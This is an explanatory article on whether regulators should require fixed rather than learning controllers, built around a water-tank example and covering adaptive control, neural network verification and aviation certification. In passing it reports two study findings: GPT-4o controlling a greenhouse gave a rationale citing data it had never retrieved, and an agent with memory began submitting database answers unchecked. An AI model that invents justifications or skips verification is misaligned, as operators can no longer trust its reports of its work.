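# When regulators should require non-learning controllers instead of adaptive AI

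## What separates a fixed controller from one that learns?

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and acts on a machine, a patient or a network to keep some quantity where people want it. Thermostats, autopilots and insulin pumps are all controllers. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule that turns a reading into an action. Developers can now train a program on data to produce the action instead, and can let the program keep changing after it enters service. Regulators of aircraft, railways, medical devices and public infrastructure have made different decisions about how much of this to permit. These decisions are difficult partly because "adaptive" and "learning" each cover several kinds of machine, and "non-learning" covers two kinds of controller.

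### A water tank

A pump fills a tank from the top, and water drains through a hole in the bottom. A sensor measures the water level. The controller compares the level with a target, called the setpoint, and sets the pump's flow rate. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the world. The new flow changes the level, the sensor measures it again, and this cycle, called the control loop, repeats.

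The numbers here come from Wolfram's *PID Control of a Tank Level*, a teaching demonstration, except that flows below are in cubic metres per minute. The tank has a base of 1 square metre and a target level of 2 metres. Water leaves faster when the tank is fuller: the outflow is 0.5 × √level. A common choice for this job is a proportional-integral controller:

inflow = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error

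The error is the target minus the level, and the accumulated error is the sum of all errors so far, each multiplied by the time it lasted. Engineers choose two numbers, the gains Kp and Ki. Suppose they set Kp to 0.6 and Ki to 0.2, the controller takes one reading a minute, and the level starts at 1 metre.

| Minute | Level (m) | Error (m) | Proportional term | Integral term | Inflow | Outflow | Next level (m) |
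|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.63 |

With the proportional term alone, the level would stop at about 1.12 metres. At that level the pump delivers 0.53 cubic metres a minute and the same amount drains through the hole, so the tank stays permanently 88 centimetres short, a gap engineers call the offset. A larger gain shrinks the offset but makes the response swing more, according to Control Guru, a tutorial site. The integral term removes the offset because it keeps growing while any error remains. It settles only when it supplies, by itself, the 0.71 cubic metres a minute that drain away at 2 metres.

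The integral term is also a kind of memory, so the same controller can set different flows at the same level, depending on what happened earlier. Engineers call a running number like this part of the controller's state, and use "parameters" for numbers that define the rule, such as the gains. Here the parameters never change, although the state changes every minute. This is a fixed controller because engineers specified its behaviour and no part of it was trained on data.

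### Letting the rule change

Now suppose the tank widens to 2 square metres above the 1.5-metre mark. A given flow moves the level half as fast there, so the engineers double the gains for that region and store both pairs in a table. The controller looks up the pair that fits the current level. This common technique is called gain scheduling. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011), a standard textbook, gives the example of airliner autopilots that change their settings with speed and altitude. It classifies the technique as "open-loop adaptive control", which could mislead someone drafting a rule against adaptive systems. The gains in use change in service, but engineers computed every entry in advance, so the controller is still fixed. If somebody drops a concrete block into the tank, the table becomes wrong and the controller does not correct it.

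A table is enough when the process changes in a known way. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, a survey, reserves the word "adaptive" in its narrower sense for controllers of fixed structure that adjust their own parameters from information gathered during operation. Suppose limescale narrows the hole, so that the outflow coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and nobody notices. The engineers have given the controller an extra term, as in Virtual Labs' *Two Tank Water Level Control*, that supplies in advance the flow needed to hold the target. That flow is k × √2, where k is the controller's estimate of the coefficient. They have also given it an equation for correcting k every minute:

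new k = old k − 0.5 × (observed rise − predicted rise) × √level

At a level of 1 metre and an inflow of 0.8, the old estimate predicts a rise of 0.30 metres, but the level rises 0.40 metres. The equation then lowers k from 0.5 to 0.45, which reduces the advance flow from 0.71 to 0.64. A minute later, with the level at 1.4 metres, the equation lowers k again, to 0.415.

In classical adaptive control, a few parameters change in service, by an equation that engineers chose and analysed. Landau and colleagues describe this as a second loop above the ordinary one, which only finds good parameter values for a controller whose structure the engineers have already fixed. They insist that such a controller is not a "black box", since its designers need to know a good deal about the plant beforehand. It can still go wrong where that knowledge is incomplete. In one of their simulations, the plant slows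 down partway through the run. An ordinary fixed controller then performs badly, while a fixed controller designed to tolerate such changes remains acceptable. Adding adaptation to the ordinary controller restores its performance after a while, but leaves a small, fast oscillation because the real plant has dynamics that the fitted model lacks. Filtering the data used for adaptation removes the oscillation.

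Whether to call any of this "learning" is largely a matter of convention. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) covers seven decades of adaptive control and describes the estimation of unknown parameters as its overlap with machine learning.

A neural network could replace the equations. It is a long series of simple arithmetic steps with thousands or more adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers collect records of levels, flows and results, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well. The developers then freeze the weights, which stay as constant in service as the gains in the first controller. Unlike the gains, the weights came from training. Engineers chose the data, the size of the network and the scoring method, but not the value of any particular weight.

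The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls such a frozen model "learned AI", and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls it "locked". The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that designers cannot trace the model's weights back to the aircraft's requirements, as engineers do with ordinary software. Industrial plants already use frozen models. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, some of the small computers that control pumps and valves now run lightweight pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies. A developer may retrain a frozen model on records from service and issue a new version, which the FAA expects to go through safety assessment before use.

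A controller keeps learning if its developers leave the training program running. The FAA calls this "learning AI". Every minute, the program slightly changes thousands of weights, so a level of 1.5 metres can produce a different flow on Friday than it did on Monday, even if the preceding hour was identical. The FAA holds that nobody can approve each version of such a system, so the safety argument has to cover the learning itself. In a glossary of digital-health terms, the FDA likewise refers to a "defined learning process" that changes the model's behaviour.

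The limescale correction was also a defined process, and it differs less in kind from learning than the labels suggest. But k stands for the size of a hole. An engineer can measure the hole and forbid the controller to use a value of k above 0.5. A weight in a network usually corresponds to nothing that anyone could measure in the tank, so an engineer who limits it learns little about how much water the pump will deliver.

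### A language model in the loop

The remaining case is a language-model agent, in which a program turns the written outputs of a large language model, trained on text to do many tasks, into actions. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, tested one on a tank much like this one. Their prompt gave the model the current level, a forecast peak, the critical threshold, the permitted drain rates and extracts from an operating manual, and asked for three plans to lower the water. A separate program applied each plan to the forecast and picked the one with the lowest peak. In 15 simulated attacks on recorded data from an experimental water-treatment plant, the system kept the level below the threshold five times, which is too few for a real tank, compared with four and two for versions built on older kinds of forecasting network. No weight changed during the trials, but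 the prompt contained, as text, much of what an engineer would once have written as code, so anyone who edits the prompt changes the controller.

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, tested the effect of such an edit on physical equipment. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o set the heater and fan of a small greenhouse, then rewrote the prompt to make minimizing fan use the top priority. Fan use fell, most clearly in the versions that consulted a prediction model. Those versions also strayed further from the target temperature whenever the target dropped, because the fan was the main way to cool the greenhouse. When a database query failed in one run, the model still ordered the heater to 75% and the fan on, and its written rationale cited historical data it had never retrieved.

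In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) want operators to be able to reconfigure a controller in ordinary language. This appeals to industry because engineers must now usually rework rules and interlocks by hand for each new directive.

An agent's memory, unlike its instructions, can change without a person rewriting it. Developers usually deploy language-model agents with frozen parameters, but many agents keep notes or transcripts of past tasks and read them back in later. As *Memento-Skills* (2026) puts it, "the policy changes because the memory changes". In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-sized open model on 109 tasks in programming, databases, office applications and a simulated laboratory. With frozen weights, the model succeeded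 28.8% of the time without memory and 49.4% with its own past attempts in view. Updating the weights in service, without memory, raised success to only 37.0%. Memory also made the agent increasingly likely to submit answers to the database tasks without first running a query to check them.

These were not control tasks, so the effect may differ in size for pumps, but the mechanism would still apply because it is only past text entering the model's input.

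Sometimes a learning system's memory looks like a rule book. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had an agent handle simulated bank customers and write one "when–then" rule after each episode, and no human edited the rules. The agent came to succeed 1.6 times as often as one without memory when it was told only whether each case had ended correctly, and 2.6 times as often when it was shown the right answer after each failure. Rules written by one model also raised the success rate of a different model that read them. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system. In the tank, a learning controller might write itself a rule that an engineer could well have written, such as "when the pump restarts after a stop, cut the flow early".

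### Two rules under one name

A regulator who requires a "non-learning" controller could mean either of two rules. A no-learned-parts rule bans any trained component from a function, even a frozen one. A no-learning-in-service rule allows trained components if their developers freeze them before use.

| Controller | What can change in service | Who decided how | No-learned-parts rule | No-learning-in-service rule |
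|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gains | State only | Engineers wrote the whole rule | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gains from a table | Which gains apply | Engineers computed every entry | Allowed | Allowed |
| Classical adaptive control | A few parameters | Engineers chose and analysed the update equation | Allowed, unless an estimate counts as "learned" | Depends on the drafting |
| Frozen neural network | State only | Training set the weights; engineers chose the data and the scoring | Excluded | Allowed |
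| Continually learning network | Any of the weights | Engineers chose the update method; data from service do the rest | Excluded | Excluded |
| Language-model agent with frozen parameters | Instructions, documents, memory | Whoever writes the text, including the agent's own program | Excluded | Allowed, if the rule looks only at parameters |

The two rules differ most clearly on the frozen network, and much of the disagreement between industries is about that case. The language-model agent is hard to classify under either rule.

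An agent can nearly double its success rate through experience and still comply with a rule against learning in service, because none of its parameters change. A broader rule against controllers whose past experience alters their response to a given reading would also exclude the plain proportional-integral controller, because its accumulated error has that effect. The accumulated error is harmless because it is a single number, and engineers worked out beforehand everything it can do to the flow. Nobody can do this for a page of an agent's notes, so a rule intended to keep behaviour fixed would have to freeze the instructions, documents and memory along with the weights, or treat every edit to them as a modification of the controller.

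The no-learned-parts rule keeps the agent out of the control loop, but it is unclear where the loop ends. Suppose the agent only sends a target water level to an ordinary proportional-integral controller. The controller has no learned part, yet a trained model now determines how full the tank gets. The model may also have finished its work before the tank ever holds water. *AI Control Scientist* (2026) describes language-model agents that turn a written requirement into a model of the plant, controller code and tuned parameters, and check them in simulation. The result could be the same two-gain equation as before. No trained component would run in service, though engineers would not quite have specified the behaviour themselves. That should satisfy a regulator who wants a control rule that people can inspect, but one who wants a responsible person to have understood the rule will also ask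 for an engineer's review.

### Safety functions, and what binds whom

How much the difference between fixed and learning controllers matters depends on the controller's job. Suppose the tank also has a float switch that cuts the pump's power when the water reaches 2.5 metres. The switch prevents a flood if the controller misbehaves, but if the switch fails too, water may reach electrical equipment with people beside it. The switch therefore performs a safety function, which is one whose failure can directly lead to injury, death or major damage. A regulator might accept a trained network for holding the water level but refuse one in the switch. Systems in which a simple monitor can override a complex controller depend on this separation between control and safety.

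Engineers specify how reliable a safety function must be with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, as defined in IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The level applies to the function, whatever technology performs it. For a function that rarely has to act, like that of the float switch, SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands, and SIL 4, the strictest, allows up to one in ten thousand.

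Assurance means showing that a system is good enough for its job. The FAA defines safety assurance as all the activities and documents that give sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable. For the float switch, these might be drawings, failure records and a test with a bucket. A trained network needs more evidence, because test runs alone cannot show that its risks are acceptable.

Laws, standards and guidance differ in legal force. Laws and regulations are binding, but they can leave the method of compliance open. American aviation regulations, for example, require that equipment perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and largely leave the method to the manufacturer. Standards, usually written by industry bodies, supply the method. A regulator may accept a standard as one way of showing compliance with the law, in which case a manufacturer can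 depart from it but has to convince the regulator another way. Guidance is advisory. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers how a manufacturer can get later changes to a device approved in advance, carries the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations".

A strongly worded "should not" can thus lack legal force. CISA and ASD's ACSC, writing with seven other agencies, advise the owners of operational technology (the computers that run physical plant) that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", but they state that their document imposes no requirements. An owner who connected a language model to the float switch would be ignoring the advice of nine agencies in seven countries, but would be breaking the law only if some other text prohibited it.

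## Why is it harder to show that a learning controller is safe?

Engineers have an established way of arguing that critical software is safe, which *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes for civil aircraft. Safety engineers list the ways each function could fail, grade each failure from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and set its maximum probability per flight hour. System engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for individual items, and programmers write code to meet them. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers of the most critical code trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and each line back to a requirement. They also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. A line that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

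Suppose the water-tank controller must stop the pump above 2.4 metres, just below the float switch. In a fixed controller, one line compares the level with 2.4 and sets the flow to zero. A reviewer can find that line and check both outcomes with two tests, at 2.39 and 2.41 metres. A trained network's code is a short loop that multiplies and adds. Whatever makes the pump stop is somewhere in thousands of weights, so the reviewer has no single line to check. Code coverage means little here, because a handful of test inputs will run every line of the loop whether the weights are good or bad.

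Luettig and colleagues met this problem in their own system, which recognises the type of lamp connected to an aircraft's electronics from the lamp's electrical behaviour. One requirement is that it accurately identify each known LED colour. Confusing two colours is a minor nuisance, but treating some other device as an LED could start a fire, which they class as catastrophic. The system learned to separate LEDs from other devices by training on laboratory measurements, so a reviewer has to judge those measurements instead of a written rule. The researchers conclude that current aerospace standards do not apply directly, partly because data specify the system's behaviour and partly because inspecting a model's internals verifies little.

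There is still no settled replacement for the missing links. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for data that are representative, relevant, complete and accurate. They also ask for evidence that the model copes with inputs absent from its training and with disturbed or unexpected ones. They still include traceability, but only "where applicable". They deal only with frozen networks and do not say how much of this evidence is enough for a given level of risk. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, concludes that both assurance and certification still need significant advances.

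### How much testing can prove

A developer who cannot trace a requirement to a weight can still run the controller and count its failures. Suppose it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

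e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a controller must therefore run for about 3 billion hours without a failure.

| Target (failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | With 1 unit | With 100 units | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months | 12.5 days |
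| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years | 340 years |

The strictest target in the table comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in the fleet. They do not consider the target excessive, because an aircraft has many such systems.

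In another paper from the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the limit. They considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once its developers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

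They did find an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take only 16 days. Many safety functions fit this description. The same formula works for the float switch if we count demands instead of hours. Showing that the switch fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, the limit for SIL 4, takes about 30,000 successful trials, or three weeks on a test bench at one trial a minute. A frozen network doing the switch's job could go through the same trials, provided the simulated floods resembled real ones.

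### A new version every day

If 1,000 tank controllers receive a new version every day, each version runs for at most 24,000 hours across the fleet before it is replaced. Even a day without failures therefore supports a claim of no better than 3/24,000, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. If the fleet ran one version for a year without failures, it would accumulate 8.76 million hours, enough to support a claim 365 times as strong. An operator who needs to show a rate of 10⁻⁵ would have to keep each version for twelve and a half days, and would have the evidence only when the next version was due.

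Safety is even harder to show if each controller learns from its own tank. After the first day, no two units are alike, so each version has only 24 hours of operation on a single unit as evidence. Twenty-four hours without a failure rules out only failure rates above one every eight hours.

This calculation assumes that no evidence carries over from one version to the next. That is a harsh assumption, since Tuesday's controller may be very like Monday's. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same question for bug fixes. They argue that a bad fix can make a program less safe by any amount, and the only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. As those hours accumulate, the evidence from before the fix becomes relevant again. Retraining makes the problem harder because it may change every weight, whereas a bug fix usually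 changes a few lines that a colleague can read.

Developers can reuse some of the evidence from earlier versions if they limit how much each update changes the controller. Suppose they prove that, at every level the sensor can report, the flow set by today's version differs from yesterday's by at most 0.01 cubic metres a minute. If the tank had been steady at 2 metres, that much extra water would raise the level by only about 6 centimetres, even if the controller did nothing to correct it. Most of the evidence for yesterday's version would still apply. But developers have to compare each new version with one that somebody approved. If they compare it only with the previous day's, a hundred permitted updates could increase the flow by a cubic metre a minute.

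Bounds of this kind are easier to establish in classical adaptive control. Engineers can test the limescale correction across the permitted range of its one parameter, k, before installation, so k will not take an untested value in service. They must also check how quickly k may change.

### Conditions that the tests left out

Hours of testing are evidence of safety only if the test conditions resemble those in service. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when a trained model's inputs in service come from a different mix of conditions than its inputs in training and testing.

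*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for tools that verify neural networks. One test used networks that recognise German traffic signs. One of these networks was 96% accurate on German signs, 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese signs, even though the researchers had kept only the kinds of sign that the foreign collections share with the German one. A developer who had tested it only on German signs would have had no reason to expect such a drop.

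Changed conditions can also make fixed controllers perform worse, as the concrete block in the tank showed. But an engineer can use the two-gain equation to work out what flow the controller will set at 3 metres, a level the tank has never reached. A network will also set some flow at 3 metres, but no engineer chose that flow and the training data didn't determine it. Agogino and colleagues therefore want developers to specify an "operational design domain", the range of inputs and conditions for which they built the model. A monitor can then raise an alarm at 3 metres because that level is outside the range. Limescale is harder to catch this way, because it changes the relation between flow and level while every level stays within its usual range.

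Continual learning could help, since a controller that retrains on current data may follow the limescale as it builds up. But a controller's own actions determine which data it receives. A good controller keeps the water near 2 metres, so after a few months almost all of its recent data come from there. Training continues to adjust weights that also control the flow at 1 metre, and those data don't show whether the response at 1 metre is getting worse. The operator may find out after a power cut, when the tank has drained. A frozen network has the same gap in its data if its developers collected too little at low levels, but its response at 1 metre remains the one they tested.

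Because of the same feedback, running Tuesday's version of the controller on Monday's records can't count as another day without failure. The recorded levels resulted from the flows that Monday's version ordered. If Tuesday's version had ordered more water at noon, every later reading would have been different. Replaying records can reveal an absurd output, but only a real tank or a simulator can show whether the new version keeps the level under control, and a simulator needs separate evidence that it is accurate.

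### Failures that arrive together

Pumps wear out at different times, so a water company with 1,000 tanks can plan for breakdowns spread over time. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each tank, it would expect one failure about every four days. If the failures instead came from a flaw in a shared update, a regional storm could trigger them all at once. The rate per tank could be the same, but the company would see no failures for about eleven years and then lose all 1,000 tanks in an afternoon. A regulator who looks only at the failure rate of a single unit will miss the risk of simultaneous failure.

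Sharing also weakens the daily-update calculation, because a thousand tanks in one region have the same weather. Their 24,000 hours repeat one day's conditions a thousand times.

Duplication is the usual defence against hardware failure, but it does little against a flaw that every copy shares. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second and each err once in a million runs. The voting system fails about once in 100 million hours if their errors are independent, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if the errors coincide. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Three copies of one network would share every flaw, and separately trained networks would probably share many if they had learned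 from the same data.

Developers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. But ten controllers running for one day gather only 240 hours of operation. If none of them fails, that rules out failure rates above one in 80 hours, but not lower rates. Waiting longer at each stage gives better evidence but slows learning.

### Complexity without learning

The limit on testing applies whether or not a controller learns. Both 1993 papers are about programs that people wrote line by line. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the suggestion to build critical functions in hardware instead, since a circuit that does an equally complicated job may be just as hard to validate. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. No realistic test programme would find such faults, even in a fixed controller.

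Regulators still approve complex fixed software without asking for 3 billion hours of testing. The aviation figure that Littlewood and Strigini quote excludes software faults. For software faults, approval depends on the chain from requirements to code and tests, and on the judgement of the people who review it. But Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case.

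Critical software is supported mainly by the chain of reasoning and the record of failure-free running. A simple fixed controller can have both. A frozen network loses much of the chain, but it can build up a record as well as any other program. For a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a hundred units need to run without failure for only four months. Continual learning weakens the record too, unless the developers can bound the changes. The developers of a very large hand-written program can trace every line and still fail to foresee how the lines interact, so a regulator should not assume that such a program has better support than a small frozen network.

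### What proofs about networks cover

Mathematical proof offers a third kind of support, and for small networks it now works well. Suppose training has produced this very small network for the tank:

flow = 0.6 × max(0, 2 − level) + 0.3 × max(0, level − 1)

The developers want to prove that the flow never exceeds 0.8 cubic metres a minute at any level between 1 and 2 metres. The first term is at most 0.6 and the second at most 0.3, which gives a bound of 0.9. This is too high to prove the claim, but the two terms never reach their maximum at the same level, so the developers split the range. Between 1 and 1.5 metres, the terms are at most 0.6 and 0.15, a total of 0.75. Between 1.5 and 2 metres, they are at most 0.3 each, a total of 0.6. Both totals are below 0.8, so the claim holds at every level in the range, including levels nobody has tested.

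Verification tools apply the same idea to much larger networks, with tighter bounds and many more splits. They also search for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on some of the networks were as follows.

| What the network does | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
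| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Certifies that a control system stays safe | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Sets the output of power stations | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifies images (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
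| Recognises traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how much has been proved about it. For the largest network, the tool proved that slight changes to the pixels of particular photographs would not alter the answer, but the proof does not cover other photographs. For the drone, it proved stability across bands of states around the target. The safety certificates are stronger still, because their proofs cover every state within set limits and show that a system that starts safe will stay safe. For the power stations, the question was whether the network's settings could break limits on generation, voltage or line loads by more than a set tolerance when demand varies.

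Many controllers are easier to prove safe than systems that interpret images, because they read only a few sensors. The certificates cover systems with two to six state variables, few enough for a tool to check the whole range. Developers could probably prove that a small frozen network for the water tank is safe at every possible level, a proof that most hand-written programs lack. The tool also answered many of the collision-avoidance questions in about two seconds each. At that speed, developers could prove the same properties for every daily version without relying on evidence from the day before.

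A proof covers only properties that have been stated as a formula. It is easy to write a formula for "the flow never exceeds 0.8" but hard to write one for "the camera recognises a person". Proving a limit on the flow does not prove that the tank will not overflow, because that also depends on the drain, the sensor and the delay between them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) therefore treats verifying networks inside a control loop as a separate problem, which has its own competition. The drone proofs do take the loop into account, but they represent the drone's motion with a second small network trained to imitate it, so they apply to the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

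The tools also make mistakes. In the main track, eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, in a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. On the small transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, against 123 for the winner. The test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have escaped notice. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

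In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) called the verification of neural networks "an open problem", and Ladner and colleagues repeated the phrase a year later. Current tools are far from being able to verify language models. The closest test in the 2026 competition used two networks with about 4,000 parameters each, which classify sentences after a language model has turned them into lists of numbers. The tools settled all 1,080 questions about these networks and found counterexamples for 662, but they did not check the language model itself.

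## How has aviation treated learning components?

An aircraft controller that adjusted itself in flight was in use decades before anyone wrote guidance on trained neural networks, and it contributed to a fatal accident.

### The X-15 and the F-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect at 250,000 feet, where there is hardly any air, and a strong effect at 60,000 feet. A gain that suited one height was badly wrong at the other, and the aircraft passed between them within minutes. The pilot selected the gains with switches in two of the three X-15s. The third carried the MH-96, a Honeywell system that set its own gains. It raised the gain until the aircraft began a slight, steady oscillation, called a limit cycle, which is a sign that the gain is about as high as it can safely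 go. It then lowered the gain a little. The MH-96 was a classical adaptive controller because it changed one gain for each axis of motion, by a rule that engineers had written.

The MH-96 adaptive control system worked for years. The third X-15 returned safely from 64 flights, one of which reached 354,200 feet. Major Michael Adams flew the 65th on 15 November 1967. According to NASA's account, an electrical disturbance early in the flight degraded the controls and added to his workload. He misread an instrument, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive at about 118,000 feet, still high enough to have a good chance of recovering. Then the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that kept it from reducing the pitch gain as the air thickened. The nose pitched up and down more and more violently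 until the aircraft broke apart above 60,000 feet, and Adams died. The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, the misread display and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the adaptive system.

Nobody had trained the MH-96 on data, and each number it adapted had a plain physical meaning. It failed during a dive out of a hypersonic spin, which none of the earlier flights had included. By the previous section's arithmetic, 64 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about one in 21.

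In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that changed its own weights in flight. A conventional part of the controller calculated how to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft would respond like an ideal model. The network added a correction based on the difference between the ideal and actual responses, and its weights kept changing as long as a difference remained. To create an error for the network to correct, engineers used software to freeze one of the two stabilators, the moving surfaces at the tail, which makes a pull on the stick roll the aircraft as well as raise its nose.

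Pilots then tried to hold formation with another aircraft, with the network on and with it off. NASA engineers Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch. In roll, however, the pilots tended to fall into an oscillation in which their corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other.

The test flights show that a network can learn in flight and help, at least in one axis, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could approve such a network for passenger aircraft. The pilot could return to the ordinary control laws at any time, and because the failure was simulated, ending the test restored a healthy aircraft. Returning to those laws would not repair an airliner whose tail surface had really jammed. Adaptation would be most valuable in such a failure, but these failures are so rare that developers will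 have little evidence from them.

### What DO-178C asks of software

Unlike an airliner, a research aircraft does not have to pass civil certification. Developers of airliner software usually meet certification requirements by following DO-178C, which links requirements to code and tests, as the previous section described. The FAA and its European counterpart accept the standard as a means of complying with the law, and nearly everyone uses it, although it is not itself law.

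The standard's requirements depend on the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The required code coverage also rises with the level. Suppose a line in the tank controller stops the pump if the tank level is above 2.4 metres and the sensor is healthy. At level C, a test must run that line. At level B, tests must make the whole decision come out both true and false. At level A, tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

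As the previous section explained, a trained network passes such tests whether its weights are good or bad. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes another difficulty, unrelated to opacity. Developers train a network on powerful machines with software unsuited to aircraft, then move it to a small onboard computer. The two systems may round numbers differently, so the network in the aircraft may differ slightly from the one the developers measured.

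A frozen network on suitable hardware gives the same output every time it receives the same input, as The Air Current, an aviation news publication, notes in its glossary of AI certification. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise call the outputs neither random nor unpredictable. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, raises a common objection on the page of its AI committee, *WG-114*, which describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". But repeatability is an obstacle only for a network that keeps learning. The real gap is the missing link between requirements and weights.

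Much of the existing standard still applies to trained models. The FAA proposes to treat a model first as a mathematical function that needs new kinds of evidence, and then as ordinary software and hardware that computes this function. Existing methods cover the second step. An inspector can still check that the code multiplies the specified weights in the correct order, though this does not show that training produced suitable weights.

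### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's July 2024 roadmap sets priorities but is not binding. For learned AI, meaning models that are frozen after training, the agency expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate and plans to supplement them with guidance on methods.

The FAA has no method yet for assuring AI that continues to learn in service. It describes this as a subject of ongoing research and a lower priority, and in 2024 it expected the work to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. By comparison, it thought harmonised methods even for high-criticality frozen models might be possible in three to five years. The FAA warns that a learning system may learn something wrong, or something true only of one place, and become less safe than it was when approved. New regulations may be necessary, and the FAA gives active performance monitoring and recurrent certification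 as examples. The agency has deferred a decision on learning in service without ruling it unacceptable.

The FAA advises applicants to begin where mistakes matter least, such as with functions whose failure would be minor, experimental aircraft and small drones. It wants to move to higher-risk uses as experience grows. It uses "issue papers", in which the agency and one applicant agree on how that applicant will show compliance.

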